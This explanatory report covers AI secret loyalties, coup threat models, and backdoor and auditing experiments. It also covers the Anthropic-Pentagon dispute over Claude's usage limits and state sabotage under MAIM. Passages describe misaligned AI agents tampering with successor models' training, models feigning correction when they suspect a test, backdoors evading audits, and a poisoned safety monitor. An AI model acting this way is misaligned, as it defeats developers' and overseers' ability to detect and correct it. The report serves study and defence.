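| Insiders | Ideology, a grievance, recruitment by a foreign state | Their own jobs | Moderately likely |
| Misaligned AI agents | Preserving goals their developer did not intend | Work on training data and code | No rating, but may become capable soon |
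| Terrorist organisations | Political aims, weakening US forces | Public data | Moderately likely to try, less likely to succeed |

States have the money, the skill and a record of similar operations. But exposure could bring retaliation and use up hacking tools they would rather save for other targets.

Insiders already have access and know where monitoring is weak. Banerjee and Aarne are especially wary of executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers have less authority but work more directly with the data and weights. The threat of prison may deter some insiders, but Banerjee and Aarne think courts have not yet tested whether the main US computer-crime law covers an employee who corrupts a model using legitimate access.

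A misaligned AI agent could tamper with the training of its successor to pass on its own goals, without any human attacker. Terrorist groups mostly lack the skill for anything beyond crude poisoning of public data, but better AI hacking tools could change that.

Banerjee and Aarne rank criminals low because corrupting a model pays badly compared with ransomware or selling stolen weights. They consider a scheme in which criminals poison a model used by investors to favour certain shares, then buy those shares before its recommendations spread. The criminals could not predict how far the model would move the market, and regulators look for suspicious trades. This argument is convincing for a gang working alone, but a gang that had broken into a supplier of training data, as in the Mercor case, could sell its access to a state that had more use for it.

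### How a few people could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes how secret loyalties could enable a coup. Even dictators need other people, and those people can resist. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign and employees can go to the press. The paper argues that AI systems that surpass human experts could replace these people, and that someone could make all of the systems loyal to one person.

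The replacement workforce could be very large. Davidson and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough computing power for about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems needed as much computing power as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

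of them. A coup may not need a large force, either. According to the paper, ten soldiers carried out the one in Ghana in 1981.

Some of the paper's scenarios need no secret loyalty. A president could insist that military robots obey the president over the law, or a small group with sole access to the best hacking systems could take over the army's robots. Secret loyalties matter most for someone outside the chain of command, such as the head of a leading AI company. In that scenario, the head tells the company's AI research systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her. That generation builds the one after it, and so on, until the company's models design or control weapons. The army tests the weapons before using them, but by then the original tampering is several generations old.

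Davidson and colleagues consider company leaders the most likely culprits. A foreign state could start the same chain if it recruited someone with enough access to the first generation of models.

### Where the argument could fail

The attacker has to plant the intended loyalty and not a broader one. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) imagines someone trying to make Claude favour Kim Jong Un on questions about Korea. Claude might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, which would be much easier to notice. Banerjee thinks attackers can probably avoid this, because researchers have already planted loyalties that stayed narrow.

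The loyalty then has to survive the rest of training. If an attacker plants it nine months into a year-long run, three months of legitimate training could remove it. Banerjee concludes that the model would have to resist correction, for instance by pretending to have changed when it suspected a test. Planting the loyalty at the end of training would only delay the problem, because developers keep updating models after release.

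It is harder to assess whether a loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors. A successor trained from scratch does not inherit its predecessor's aims, so the loyal model would have to alter the new model's data or training code without anyone noticing. If each handover had a 90% chance of success, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of five successes in a row would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Davidson and colleagues expect later handovers to be easier than the first, because loyal systems would be doing much of the development work and could help hide the changes. They accept that people who kept overseeing development could still catch the tampering. The argument is therefore strongest for a company that has automated both its research and most of the checking.

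Comparing models from different companies could also expose a secret loyalty. A single principal is unlikely to have corrupted them all, so a customer could give several models the same task and investigate where they disagree. Banerjee considers this a major advantage over dealing with accidental misalignment, which might affect every company's models in similar ways. However, Banerjee also thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead, leaving no equally capable model for comparison.

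Finally, the armed forces would have to give AI systems control of enough weapons. Davidson and colleagues expect military rivalry to overcome much of the natural caution about doing so. Governments have a lot of control over this step, since they can buy from several suppliers and limit how many systems one person commands. But separate suppliers would offer little protection if they all used the same company's AI to design their products.

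A coup requires all of these steps to succeed, but a state that only wants security flaws in a rival's software needs far fewer of them.

### What researchers have planted and found

Experiments on this problem began with backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues showed that a planted backdoor could survive safety training, as Lamerton and Roger (2026) recount in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Training the model to resist attempts to provoke the bad behaviour could hide the backdoor instead of removing it. Several of the same researchers later helped show that simple measurements of a model's internal activity can detect such backdoors, but it is unclear whether these measurements would work on a model trained to evade detection.

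In 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise in which some teams planted a hidden objective in a model and others tried to discover it with varying amounts of access. The searchers could recover the objective with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into patterns people can interpret. Lamerton and Roger say asking the model never worked under realistic conditions, although *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls the results mixed.

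Lamerton and Roger then trained Qwen models to be loyal to a specific politician. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 60,237 artificial conversations. In some, the user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, and the model encouraged the user to act, even if that meant violence or sabotage. In others, the user lacked such views or the beneficiary was a different politician, and the model refused.

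Regardless of size, the trained models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations with the wrong kind of user and at most 1% of those involving another politician. When the researchers left out the examples of refusal, the 7-billion-parameter model also helped other politicians 19% of the time. Its loyalty had spread in roughly the way Banerjee describes, and the attacker had to supply careful counterexamples to prevent this.

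The researchers tested whether auditors could find the loyalty by questioning the models in five ways, without looking at their internal workings. The auditors found nothing when they knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when they also knew what kind of user would activate this one. Once they knew the politician's name, the best result was 17%, from direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model. Petri, a program in which an AI model conducts long test conversations with another, did little better without full information. Even with full information, a loyal-looking answer was not good evidence of tampering, because the smallest model gave such answers in 70% of Petri's conversations without the loyalty training.

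Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, rate 100 random samples from each mixture. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, Haiku gave seven samples the worst rating, and five of them were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, it gave three samples the worst rating, and one was poisoned. They point out that one correct warning is enough to start an investigation. But each set of 100 also produced two false alarms, and at that rate a developer checking a million conversations would have about 20,000 false alarms to look into.

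In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a wider range of behaviours. They gave each of 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, again Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour.

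The investigator included the right answer in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model. The rate rose to 58% with a tool that wrote many openings for the model to continue. Such tools helped much less when models had learned their behaviour from example conversations rather than from documents describing it. Tools for looking inside the model helped with some of the easier cases, but one meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%.

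These success rates are much higher than those of Lamerton and Roger partly because the task was easier. Behaviours such as flattery appear in ordinary conversations, and every model in the test had something to find. A real auditor would not know whether there was anything to find and would not get ten guesses without consequences. But a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might have found more.

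Access to a model's weights does not guarantee that a defender will find a backdoor either. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors for *ToxScreen*. They assumed that the defender had the weights and knew which harmful behaviour to look for, but did not have the training data. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, on roughly 150 prompts each. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. Three searches that used more sophisticated methods never found the trigger, and instead found general ways to make the model misbehave.

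That result makes the successful method look better than it is, because the researchers put the trigger on the list. A real defender would have to guess it, and there are far more possible phrases than single tokens. Some of the models had no trigger phrase and instead wrote negatively about a particular famous person whenever that person came up, which is closer to a loyalty. Hughes and colleagues concluded that no method reliably found every backdoor, but that a model that was unusually easy to manipulate in many ways deserved suspicion.

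### How far this is from a loyal spy

The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted is much more limited than the one Davidson and colleagues fear. Their models encouraged a certain kind of user to take certain kinds of action. They did not make plans, look for other ways to help the politician or try to influence a successor model. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes it as an open question whether current methods can produce a model that does these things.

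Even this narrow loyalty took many training examples to plant. In the same set-up, a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty needed about 60,000 to work 70% of the time. The finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor is therefore a poor guide to how much poisoned data a loyalty would require. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-funded attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable.

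A broader loyalty might be easier to catch, because it would affect the model's behaviour in more situations. But a model able to plan how to pursue it might also be better at recognising tests. Experiments on models that cannot plan this way do not show which effect would matter more.

### Four ways to defend a model

Banerjee and Aarne recommend using four defences together because they consider all of them underdeveloped. Infrastructure security, one of the four, is meant to stop an attacker from changing anything. A developer would sign finished models, keep training data on drives that nobody can overwrite, store copies in different places and require several people to approve changes. Hardware would regularly check that the model in public use was still the approved one. The developer would protect its data filters in the same way, since an attacker could replace a good filter with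 a weaker one. Companies put these measures off partly because they slow researchers down.

Data auditing means searching the training data for poisoned examples and trying to trace bad behaviour to the examples that caused it. Lamerton and Roger's results support this approach, but their poisoned conversations openly showed the behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique that could detect the attack.

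Model auditors test the finished model. Banerjee argues that they have an advantage in looking for secret loyalties because there are few plausible principals, the people or groups a model might secretly serve. He estimates perhaps 25 important ones, or 500 to 2,000 including every insider with the right access. An auditor can test a model's loyalty to each and compare the results. When Lamerton and Roger's auditors knew which politician the model served and what activated its loyalty, their questions drew loyal answers 18% of the time for that politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others.

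The hard part is guessing the condition. Testing 25 principals under 100 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 50,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search prohibitively expensive. A large developer could probably afford 50,000 automated conversations, but it could not be sure that the 100 conditions included the right one.

The fourth defence, AI control, restricts and monitors a model while it is in use, in case the other defences have failed. But attackers can also target the monitor. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples put a backdoor into a safety filter.

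Banerjee suggests that a developer could also monitor what its employees ask its AI systems, since an attacker who uses an AI system to plant a loyalty has to tell it what to do. This might catch a recruited engineer. It would be less effective against an executive who can bypass the monitoring, and Banerjee considers executives among the most likely attackers.

### What Banerjee and Aarne want from government

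Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government pay for regular practice attacks on AI companies. They base the proposal on Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to expose serious weaknesses in military networks. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' systems, and private specialists would try to poison models on separate test machines. One or two volunteer companies would go first. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for companies with large federal contracts.

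They also want NIST to write voluntary standards for protecting models from tampering as well as theft, with three levels that match RAND's SL3 to SL5. Third, they propose a centre, run by the Department of Homeland Security, where AI developers, data-centre operators and security agencies would share information about attacks. The centre would need explicit legal protection, because competition law might otherwise discourage companies from telling one another about data poisoning. Finally, they want government research agencies to hire three programme managers to fund work on detecting tampering, securing infrastructure and controlling models that nobody can fully trust.

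The practice attacks look the most useful of the four, since they could show whether a skilled team can plant something in a realistic system and whether the developer notices. All four proposals assume that the government is a trustworthy partner. Davidson and colleagues include heads of state among the people who might misuse AI, so they also want several independent groups to have access to the best systems, and security that protects against a company's own leaders. Neither set of measures is designed mainly for a government that openly demands changes, since such demands don't need to be detected.

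### Would ordinary security be enough?

There is a good case that ordinary security measures would be enough to prevent this kind of tampering. Someone has to plant a loyalty, and to do that they need a way to change the data, the code or the weights. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that poisoning public web pages gives an attacker enough control to create a sophisticated loyalty. If they are right, an outsider would have to break in or recruit someone, and developers already know many ways to make both harder. The large amount of data in Lamerton and Roger's experiment also suggests that an attacker would leave detectable evidence.

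However, the argument depends on much better security than leading developers appear to have. Reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which is not meant to stop state operations, and Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. Access controls also do little against people who are allowed to change the model, unless they need someone else's approval to do so. Ordinary security done well may be enough against outsiders who have no help from an insider. If a state has a recruit on the training team, the developer would also need a way to find the loyalty afterwards. Audits so far have mostly failed to do that unless the auditors already knew whom to suspect.

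## Anthropic and the Pentagon: when a government demands changes

A government can openly demand changes to a model and penalise a developer that refuses, whereas someone who wants to plant a secret loyalty has to reach the model unnoticed. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Department declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. A court in San Francisco struck down one declaration, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

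### The two limits

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), and most of the facts it sets out are undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic obtained Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It supplied a special version, Claude Gov, under a usage policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks a target without a human decision.

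In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy, instructing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but they would not close the gap in the law. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to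 another supplier.

The Department objected to a supplier having any say over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Such a requirement would be a serious drawback in a fast-moving operation, if his account is accurate. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

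A second incident added to the mistrust. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's role in the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

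### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, the Department would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other work. An order for Claude on Anthropic's usual terms would be a fairly ordinary use of the law. It is less clear that the government could use it to remove those terms, because regulations under the Act let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Forcing Anthropic to train a new version of Claude would go further, since the company would have to make a product it did not sell. The Department never carried out its threat to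 use the Act, so no court has had to decide whether the Act allows either demand.

Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger to it. The threats are easier to reconcile if the department was worried about depending on Anthropic, since a supplier's conditions matter most when the customer can't do without the product. They are hard to explain if the department feared sabotage, because it would hardly want to force Anthropic to supply more software that it expected the company to corrupt.

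Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. This ban went far beyond removing Claude from military systems, since it would have applied even to a defence contractor that used Claude only for payroll.

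More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they remained in place.

The government was still willing to work with Anthropic. On 4 March, two days after writing the memo that called the company an unacceptable risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "I think we are very close here". In April, officials discussed using the company's new Mythos model. But in June the government directed Anthropic to halt foreign use of Mythos and Fable. That directive concerned who could use the models, not what Anthropic allowed them to do. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, treats the episode as further evidence that the United States needs a more stable system of AI regulation.

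### Two laws and two courts

The Department relied on two laws that let it exclude a risky supplier. Both require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose systems it protects | The military's national security systems | Federal agencies' information technology |
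| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Which court heard the case | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
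| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It had to bring two because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review decisions under Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

The courts' first rulings differed. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation. The Department could still stop buying Claude by ordinary means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

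### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

The government's case under Section 3252 relied on a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that the Department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Those are real dangers of AI models, but the memo contained no evidence that Anthropic had planted any or could interfere with Claude once the military was using it.

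The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that, after handing the model over to the Department or a contractor, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see what users type. To alter Claude, Anthropic would have to supply a new version, which the Department and its cloud providers would test before approving. By the time Lin ruled, the government had largely dropped its claim about remote access and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic.

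Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She also found that the government should have heard from Anthropic before acting, that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the decision was arbitrary. Lin cancelled the designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

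### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Department

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier could pose a risk under Section 4713 without any bad motive, because the law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its use. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users.

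The majority also rejected Anthropic's point that it could not reach a model already in use, because the Department will need newer versions and Anthropic shapes how each of them behaves. This is the strongest part of the opinion. Testing each new version before approving it would help, but tests can easily miss hidden behaviour. However, any developer's model poses this problem, so it is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic.

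The majority rejected two further objections. Anthropic said the Department could have used less drastic measures, but the majority accepted that Hegseth wanted "a clean break" instead of a slow review of every contractor's use of Claude. Anthropic also complained that it had received no warning. The majority replied that the lack of warning had done no harm, because the company had since had a chance to respond and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

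### Punishment for speech or for a refusal?

The two courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same timeline. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it. The Department acted only when negotiations broke down, so the majority attributed its action to Anthropic's refusal rather than its campaigning. But Lin pointed out that the Department had also accepted the two restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk, and concluded that the public quarrel had prompted it to act.

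The order of events doesn't show whether the Department was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both. The best evidence for the majority is that Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier and had made it depend on the contract term. The best evidence for Lin is the severity of the response, since banning unrelated business with Anthropic would do nothing to protect a weapons system. Michael's memo also listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The Department may well have excluded Claude because of the refusal and then punished Anthropic more harshly because of the publicity.

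### Henderson's dissent and the appeals

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Because she thought the law did not authorise the designation, she did not consider the free speech claim.

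Her reading has a practical advantage, because under the majority's definition nearly any leading AI developer could count as a supply-chain risk, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. An official would still have to find that exclusion was necessary, but the majority seemed reluctant to question such findings. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words about the threats it had in mind weighed against the majority's reading. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, where the older law said "an adversary". It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that older, narrower definition.

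On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* because the court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

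The two sides had not settled by mid-November, when Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that the government would appeal Lin's ruling. Until a higher court intervenes, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the wider bans have no effect.

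### Was the dispute about the contract or the model?

Each side accused the other of interfering. Anthropic objected to the government using threats to make it remove safeguards it considered essential. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Both complaints have some basis, because the Department has authority over its operations and Anthropic has authority over how it trains and licenses Claude. The Department has the authority to refuse to buy Claude, but threatening Anthropic's business with other customers to make it change its terms is much closer to coercion.

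The Department asked Anthropic to change the contract. Lin found that the two prohibitions existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Claude Gov had software that scored the risk of users' requests, but the software could not block requests, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Her account includes no evidence that the Department asked Anthropic to retrain Claude.

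The model itself became an issue when the Department had to justify the designation. The Department's lawyers said that, whatever the contract allowed, Anthropic could secretly change Claude's behaviour in advance to reflect the company's own moral judgements. Lin noted that, if so, accepting the Department's terms on 27 February would not have removed the supposed risk. Like the Department, the D.C. Circuit majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model.

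Those restrictions had caused trouble at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside suppliers to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests the agency was unhappy with the result. The case shows that a government can have good reasons to want a model to behave differently and can get the change without threats.

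A contract that permits all lawful uses could still lead to demands for retraining. If Claude kept refusing a lawful order, the Department could reasonably say it was not getting what it paid for. Anthropic would then have to decide whether to train Claude to stop refusing. It could limit the effect by changing only Claude Gov, but it would still be altering the model's safeguards and not just its licence.

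### How China's rules reach the model

China already regulates the output of AI models. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image, along with content that many other countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism. If a service produces illegal content, the provider has to stop it, report it and correct the model, for instance through further training. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment.

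A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets tests for these duties. Developers must sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. The finished model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a set of test questions and refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid politics altogether.

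The American demand was narrower than China's rules. The Department wanted fewer limits on what one customer could do with Claude, while China prescribes what every public chatbot may tell its users. A developer that follows China's rules therefore builds the government's preferences into the model's training data and weights. The United States moved slightly in this direction with a July 2025 executive order that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order applies only to government purchases, but it leaves officials to judge what counts as neutral.

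The American pressure was worse in one respect. China published its rules in advance and applied them to all providers, whereas Hegseth and Trump announced penalties against one company on social media before the Department had made the formal findings. But Anthropic could sue the government and win at least part of its case, which a Chinese company would have little hope of doing over a rule the Communist Party considers politically important.

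### Should safeguards yield to an elected government?

There is a strong democratic argument for the Department's position. Voters can remove a president, but not the head of an AI company. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and a supplier that adds its own prohibitions replaces their judgement with its own. Commanders also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. The D.C. Circuit majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down during an operation. That worry applies much more to refusals trained into a model than to a contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce during an operation.

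The first argument for holding firm is that requiring uses to be "lawful" may rule out very little. If Anthropic is right that surveillance law has not caught up with AI, a use can be legal simply because Congress never considered it. The executive branch also makes the first judgement about what is legal, often in secret. A legal right to use an autonomous weapon does not make the model controlling it reliable, and the developer may know more than its customer about how the model fails.

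Safeguards would also matter more if loyal AI systems replaced the people who could refuse to help a leader seize power, because a developer's limits could then be one of the few checks left. But those limits are only as trustworthy as the developer, whose own leaders might misuse the same systems. Developers also cannot claim a general right to resist the state, because that would also let them ignore laws that require them to make their models safer.

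Both arguments are compatible with a rule that lets the government refuse to buy a model but not punish the company for declining a contract. Anthropic accepted this in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which says the Department "may choose its contractors" and negotiate its own terms. The rule would have allowed the Department to drop Claude in February but not to ban unrelated business.

Anthropic's refusal would not have kept AI out of autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic lost its place as a supplier. If only one company refuses, the Pentagon can buy a less restricted model from a competitor. Congress could limit both uses no matter which model the Pentagon buys, and elected lawmakers would then make the decision.

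## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: states sabotaging rival projects

A government can pressure a domestic AI company through contracts and courts, as the US Defense Department did with Anthropic. It has much less influence over developers in a rival country, but it could sabotage their work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could stop the great powers from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

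Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The proposal's name refers to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the proposal's main critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

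### Why a state would fear a rival's superintelligence

The argument begins with how fast the leading AI developer might pull ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a possible "intelligence recursion," in which a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. The copies then design the next generation of AI without human help. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

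A state that controlled a superintelligence might use it to invent weapons that no rival could resist, such as missile defences good enough to cancel out another country's nuclear arsenal. Promises not to use them would not reassure its rivals. If the state lost control of the system, the AI would threaten every country, including the state's own allies. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project whether or not it expects the developer to stay in control.

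The case for sabotage depends on one country getting far ahead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney say this may not happen, because when they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States and AI was improving without sudden jumps. They add that a country that fell behind could steal the leader's model or protect enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a gap of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. Governments would have to decide which view to believe before anyone had seen a full recursion.

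### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues set out an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that a state could take against a rival's project:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Spying | Reading developers' messages, breaking into their devices and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's power or cooling, deleting code |
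| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Stealing a rival project's model weights makes the project less threatening by narrowing the gap between the two countries, though it does not damage the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues think most of these steps would be fairly easy. They say a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging app Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Training is partly random, so engineers might mistake sabotage for bad luck. A data centre above ground cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a powerful state could block supplies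 of the best AI chips for months or years.

These weaknesses are good evidence that a state could disrupt a rival's project, but not that the state could stop it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the developer could move training to another site or rebuild the data centre. The developer might also spread the work across many locations, which would leave an attacker no obvious target.

### What Stuxnet suggests

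Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, changed the speed of uranium-enrichment centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. Someone who covertly sabotaged a training run would similarly want engineers to suspect an ordinary fault.

Stuxnet shows that a state can damage a closely guarded project without bombing it, but it is weaker evidence that sabotage can end one. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves described American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme as "ongoing" in September 2025, 15 years after the worm was discovered.

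Stuxnet is also an example of sabotage rather than deterrence. To deter a project, a state needs its rival to know about the threat beforehand, whereas Stuxnet worked because the Iranians did not know about it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue, correctly, that developers could fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out, but the developers would still have to believe that somebody was doing it. If engineers blamed every failed training run on a software bug, sabotage would delay them without deterring them.

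### What states will do and what they should do

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will sabotage any AI project that seems to threaten their survival. A government considering such a project would expect to spend a fortune on it only for rivals to disable it before it finished, so it would not start. This would work without a treaty, as long as each government understood what the others would do. They call MAIM the "default" and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

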